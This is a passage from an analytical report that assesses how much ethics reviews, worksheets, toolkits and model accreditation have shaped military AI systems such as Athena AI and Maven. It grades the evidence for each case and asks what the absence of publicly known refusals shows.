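Reviewers' influence on cancelled projects is hard to document. An army that drops a drone at the design stage may never announce the project, so the public record can omit the cases where reviewers had the most influence. Even a public cancellation may have several causes. A drone that fails its winter trials also becomes more expensive, and officials can truthfully give cost as the reason for ending it.

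Three grades separate strong accounts of influence from weak ones. Influence is "shown" if records or independent witnesses link an identifiable change in the system to the role. It is "plausible" if the change is identifiable and the explanation believable, but the account comes only from people with a stake in the result. It is "asserted" if someone claims a benefit without identifying a change to the system. The test reports on the Army's goggles and the Navy's minehunting vehicle come close to "shown", but no public case involving ethics staff does.

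### Athena AI

The best-documented case is Athena AI, targeting software from a small company in Brisbane. Its classifier looks for non-combatants, protected symbols and signs of surrender or injury, and warns the operator that a person or object cannot be targeted. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how ethicists and lawyers took part in the project from its start in 2018.

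A former military legal officer wrote scenarios involving hard decisions made with little intelligence, and academics and defence scientists reviewed them. The developers used the scenarios to plan the user interface and the rules behind it. At workshops in 2019, philosophers, lawyers and specialists in human factors considered how to express the law of armed conflict in code. They produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The team also keeps a matrix that lists each ethical risk, what to do about it, who is responsible and when they will act.

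According to Roberson and colleagues, this work changed how engineers trained the model. The software shows operators its confidence in each identification and the probability of blast damage, and engineers can trace every neural network to its training data and test results. The workshops could plausibly have led to these specific features.

However, the account comes from people close to the project. Bornstein worked for Athena AI, and four of the other five authors worked for Trusted Autonomous Systems, the government-funded research centre that helped to design the software's ethical and legal support. Athena AI also sells legal compliance as a benefit of its product, so it had a commercial reason to add such features even if no ethicists had been involved. The developers built the software to pass an Article 36 review, but it was still in testing in 2022 and they did not report a completed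 review.

Athena AI's product later moved far from its original purpose. In 2023 the company licensed its computer-vision software to Red Cat, an American drone maker. Unmanned Systems Technology (2023) reported that the software had recognised and tracked targets in thermal video from a night test flight of Red Cat's Teal 2 drone. The company's brochure, *Athena Artificial Intelligence* (2023), listed "faster and more effective sensor to effector cycles", meaning less time between spotting a target and attacking it, before better compliance with the law of armed conflict among the software's benefits.

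Inside Unmanned Systems' *Red Cat Partners with Athena AI for Artificial intelligence, Computer Vision* reported that new target-detection algorithms could be ready in as little as 72 hours. At that rate, the company could release about 60 algorithms in the six months between the framework's reviews. Engineers validate new models separately, but if an update added a new type of target, the ethicists and lawyers might not consider it for months.

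Defence Connect's *Athena AI signs trio of purchase orders with US DOD suppliers* reports further sales and says the company was promoting the development of guidance for munitions. The article does not mention the classifier for protected people and symbols, so the sales do not show that armed forces use it, although they may. Athena AI is therefore a plausible case of influence on design, but there is no public evidence that this influence reached a system in operational use.

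### The method that grew out of it

Athena AI also helped to shape Australian guidance, and its developers later presented the system as an example of that guidance. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a technical report published in February 2021, grew out of a workshop with more than 100 people from 45 organisations. It divides ethical risk into five areas: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. Project teams work through questions on 20 topics, such as supply chains and protected symbols, and can use a checklist, a risk matrix and a plan for legal and ethical assurance.

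Athena AI's development is not an independent test of whether the Method works, because lessons from it went into the Method. Teams also had no duty to use the Method. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) described the workshop's suggestions as a "starting point", and Devitt and Copeland noted later that year that Australia had not adopted an AI governance framework specifically for defence.

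A three-month study that began in November 2020 was the first to formally apply the Method. In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) used it to examine an imagined system that would let one person control several uncrewed vehicles. They based the system on Allied IMPACT (AIM), a research system built by Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. In a 2018 exercise, one AIM operator managed 17 vehicles, a job that might otherwise have required 68 people.

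Gaetjens and colleagues advised developers to consider a slower or less accurate algorithm if it better supported the way people ought to make decisions. They also found that Defence needed a framework to establish who was accountable for decisions made with AI. They reported no resulting change to AIM, which was a research system. Defence created its Accountable Officers in 2026. The study may have contributed to that policy, but no public record connects them, and Defence could have taken the same idea from its allies.

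Kate Devitt helped to write the Method, the account of Athena AI, and the AIM study. The creators of a new method are usually the first to try it, but this means the main public evidence for the Method comes from a small group of people who believed in it.

### Worksheets at the Defense Innovation Unit

In November 2021, DIU published guidelines for applying the Pentagon's AI principles to the commercial technology it buys. They consist of worksheets that suppliers and officials complete when they plan, develop and deploy a system. Jared Dunnmon, DIU's technical director for AI, told Federal News Network that the unit offered them "not as DoD policy, but as guidelines".

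One of the first projects to use the guidelines was Countering Foreign Malign Influence. The company Quantifind built software for it to help analysts find hidden links between people and organisations in public and commercial data. Quantifind's *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department’s “Ethical Principles for AI”* says the work showed the importance of weighing the better performance of larger language models against the biases they might introduce, and of measuring both the individual models and the whole system.

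Those are useful lessons, but Quantifind does not report choosing a different model or changing the software because of them, so the claim that the guidelines improved the software is only asserted. Quantifind also says the project validated the guidelines because they "mirrored" principles it already followed. That weakens the case for influence, because a company already doing what the worksheets recommended would probably have built much the same system without them.

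The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* gives a more candid account of a year in which 11 suppliers tried the guidelines. One supplier was reluctant to explain how it checked for unintended bias because it feared revealing commercial secrets. DIU resolved the concern by promising confidentiality and asking only for a description of the measures the supplier used. This gave DIU staff evidence they might not otherwise have seen, but DIU did not identify the supplier or the system, or report that anyone changed the algorithm as a result.

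The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) wrote that a team that uses the worksheets successfully has identified and documented its problems, but has not necessarily resolved them. Few Pentagon customers set aside money to monitor a model after deployment, and to DIU's knowledge nobody in the defence establishment had yet conducted an AI audit of a deployed system. Without such audits, it is difficult to know whether any improvement made on paper carried over into use.

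The guidelines may be least useful for the riskiest systems. VentureBeat (2021) reported that Bryce Goodman, who co-wrote them, acknowledged that they might not apply to proposed national security systems with no route to responsible deployment. Someone has to refuse such systems, because completing a worksheet does not stop them.

### Accrediting the models behind Maven

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and other location data for the Pentagon, has managed Maven's image-recognition work since January 2023. In August 2024 it began testing a way to accredit computer-vision models. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, linked the programme's purpose to positive identification, because a mistake might oblige the country to apologise, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision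 model accreditation* (2024).

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *NGA Launches GEOINT-specific Artificial Intelligence Model Accreditation Pilot* (2024) explains that accreditation evaluates how a team develops and tests its model. For example, reviewers might ask whether the test images are new to the model and include snow. The announcement mentions no maximum error rate. The military was already using Maven when the pilot began, so accreditation could not have affected the original decision to field it.

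In May 2026 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) was inviting companies to submit their models for a 90-day accreditation process. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reported that companies with accredited models could have an advantage in competing for contracts. That gives suppliers a reason to improve their tests even if the agency never refuses anyone. The agency would have a veto if the military stopped buying models without accreditation, but no such rule appears to be public.

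There appears to be no public list of models that passed, failed or improved during accreditation, so for now the claim that it makes Maven's models more reliable has only been asserted. The accrediting body's independence is also limited. When the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency appointed Mark Munsell as its chief AI officer, it made him responsible for both the accreditation pilot and recommending new AI projects, while he continued to run its data and digital directorate, according to *NGA announces Chief AI Officer*.

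### No named case for the toolkit or JSP 936

Any Pentagon AI project can use the CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, released in November 2023, so it might be expected to supply better examples. Teams first write "statements of concern", short descriptions of possible harms or opportunities. They decide how to measure each one, then reduce the risks, test the results, keep records and monitor the system in use. The toolkit marks some questions as "gates", which teams should address before they continue.

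The toolkit is voluntary, so these gates are only recommendations, and the US Department of Defense lets each project set its own thresholds. The drone's developers, for example, could decide how many tractors their software may mistake for tanks. No public source appears to identify a programme that changed its system because of the toolkit.

There also appears to be no public British case in which a review under JSP 936 or advice from the ministry's ethics panel changed a named system.

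That leaves four cases with a named system and a traceable account:

| System | Who worked on it | Reported change | Fielded? | Source of the account | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athena AI | Ethicists, lawyers and human factors specialists, from 2018 | Training, rules and operator display | Sold to American suppliers; operational use unconfirmed | Developer and funder: Roberson and colleagues | Plausible |
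| Control system based on AIM | A government official and defence scientists, 2020–21 | None; recommendations for future designs | No; AIM was a research system | The study's own authors: Gaetjens and colleagues | Asserted |
| Countering Foreign Malign Influence | DIU staff, by 2021 | Lessons about model choice and measurement | Unconfirmed | Supplier: Quantifind | Asserted |
| Maven's image-recognition models | NGA accreditation staff, from 2024 | None identified | Yes, before accreditation began | The agency and press reports | Asserted |

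### What the lack of refusals proves

None of these accounts includes a refusal. Critics can turn that pattern into an argument that responsible AI roles have no real power:

1. Reviewers with the power to refuse AI systems would sometimes use it.
2. If they used it, the public would hear about at least one refusal.
3. The public has heard of none.
4. The reviewers therefore lack the power to refuse.

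The third premise is nearly right. The main exception is DOT&E's refusal of two testing plans for unnamed programmes.

The second premise is much weaker. Suppose each refusal has a 5% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. After 20 refusals, the chance that the public had heard of none would be 36% (0.95^20). Reviewers would have to refuse 59 systems before that chance fell below 5%. If half of all refusals became public, five refusals would be enough. A lack of public refusals is therefore informative only about reviewers whose decisions usually become public. Most of the relevant decisions are classified or internal, and outsiders don't know how likely a refusal is to become public.

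A reviewer may never have refused a system because it settled every dispute by imposing conditions, or because it had nothing to refuse. By March 2019 no weapon had needed the American senior review, so the absence of refusals could not show how the officials would have treated a weapon that did.

Published rules are better evidence of power than counts of refusals. The Pentagon describes its own toolkit as having no authority, which is enough to conclude that the toolkit cannot stop a system. Britain's Second Permanent Secretary has a formal veto over severe risks, even if nobody has ever seen it used. But the rules cannot show whether the official would dare to refuse a system that ministers and generals wanted.

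### The case that teams change designs in advance

Supporters of these roles can explain the same silence differently. On their account, teams expect a review and fix the likely problems before anyone has to refuse. A good reviewer would then have few refusals to report. The argument has four premises:

1. Teams know early on that a reviewer will examine their system.
2. They expect a bad review to cost them something.
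3. They can predict what the reviewer will object to.
4. They find it easier to fix the system than to avoid or weaken the review.

Athena AI fits the first premise well because its developers worked with weapons review specialists while still designing the software. But Roberson and colleagues observe that Article 36 reviews usually happen late in procurement. A team may therefore know that a lawyer will eventually read its file but not have thought much about what the lawyer will ask.

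DIU's experience is evidence against the second premise, at least for voluntary schemes, because suppliers do not seem to have feared a bad review. Several initially answered the worksheets so briefly that officials could not tell whether they complied. Suppliers often gave low priority to tools that explain a model's output, and hesitated to share their plans for running and monitoring the model unless DIU specifically required them. Suppliers may take more care when a contract makes payment depend on an acceptable worksheet, which DIU's guidelines allow.

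The third premise requires fairly clear standards. A supplier that knows its system may misidentify at most one civilian vehicle in 1,000 can test for that before the review. The American senior review sets no maximum error rate, so it is harder to prepare for. The unpublished part of the British rules may give project staff better guidance, but a supplier may not be able to read it.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. The drone's developers could respond to a coming review by collecting winter images, but they could also call the drone semi-autonomous or, in Britain, promise mitigations that lower its risk rating. Neither would make the software better at recognising tractors. Developers who expect a review can therefore make their systems safer or just write better paperwork, and reviewers would refuse few systems either way.

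### What would tell the two explanations apart

More evidence of silence will not settle the matter, but other records could:

| Evidence | If reviewers have little power | If teams improve systems in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Design records from before and after a team learns of a review | Few differences | Dated changes that mention the expected objections |
| Similar systems with and without a review | Similar error rates and safeguards | Better results among reviewed systems |
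| Results in the first years of a new review | Few refusals from the start | More early failures, then fewer as teams learn the standard |
| What teams do after a waiver removes the review | They carry on as before | Some drop tests and safeguards they had planned |

Athena AI's risk matrix may already contain the first kind of evidence. It records actions, responsible people and dates, so earlier versions could show which features engineers added after a particular workshop. An auditor could inspect these records without publishing details of the software.

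Comparisons between reviewed and unreviewed systems need more care because reviewers usually examine the riskiest projects, which may have more faults even if the review helps. One solution is to compare projects just above and just below the threshold for review. In Britain, however, project teams influence their own ratings, so the projects just below the threshold may include those whose teams were most determined to avoid scrutiny.

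NGA's accreditation offers a simpler test of influence because reviewers examine many similar models. Suppose 30 companies each submit a model to the 90-day process. Twelve models pass at once, 12 fail at first but pass after changes, and six never pass. A list of final refusals would omit the 12 corrected models, which would be the best evidence of influence. If first-time passes rose in later years and the standard had not been relaxed, this would suggest companies were learning what to fix before they applied. The agency could publish these totals without naming a company or revealing what its model recognises.

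### Does ethics work speed adoption?

In its 2022 policy, the British ministry presented its ethical principles as a way to enable the use of AI rather than constrain it. American officials made a similar case before the Pentagon changed its approach in 2026. Vergun reports in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'* that one aim of DIU's guidelines was to accelerate programmes from the outset. DefenseScoop reported that Whitworth also expected accreditation to accelerate adoption. In his January memorandum, by contrast, Hegseth treats much of this oversight as a cause of delay.

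Ethics work could save time. A team loses less time if it collects winter images before training a model than if it does so after a failed trial. A team that has already recorded its risks and test results can also answer lawyers and security officials more quickly, which is one of the benefits the US Department of Defense claims for the toolkit.

There is very little measured evidence, however, and it concerns time and money spent more than saved. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) estimated that each worksheet takes two to six hours per stage, or 6 to 18 hours over the three stages, varying widely with risk. That is little for a year-long project, but it excludes review meetings and the specialists who supported each project. DIU called the demand for staff "considerable" even though it had tried to keep the process light. Roberson and colleagues also acknowledge that responsible innovation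 can take companies a good deal of time and money.

DIU reported that suppliers with a good understanding of responsible AI tended to perform better overall. It gave no figures, and with only 11 suppliers, a few unusual companies could produce this pattern. A well-run company is also likely to do both its engineering and its worksheets well. The finding supports asking about responsible AI when choosing a supplier, but it does not show that the worksheets helped suppliers work faster.

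Accreditation can save work and still cause delay. Suppose four military services would each spend 40 days checking an image-recognition model. If they all accept NGA's accreditation instead, one 90-day review replaces 160 days of work. But if the services would have run their checks at the same time, they must now wait 90 days for the model instead of 40. Ninety days is also three times the Pentagon's 30-day goal for new commercial models. Whether accreditation speeds adoption depends on how many checks it replaces and whether those checks would have happened one after another.

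Other evidence shows that projects can move quickly without ethics work. NATO bought Maven within six months of outlining its requirement, with no public sign that its review board took part. Roberson and colleagues report that Athena AI's reputation for careful design brought the company more business, but that benefit is not speed, and the claim comes from the company's own side. Officials disagree about whether ethics work speeds projects up or slows them down, and neither group appears to have published a comparison of similar projects with and without it.

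DIU could run a randomised trial fairly cheaply. It could take new low-risk projects, choose half of them at random to complete the worksheets, and record how long each system takes to reach its users. It should keep recording for a year or two after delivery, because a system could arrive a month early and then spend six months out of service for repairs.
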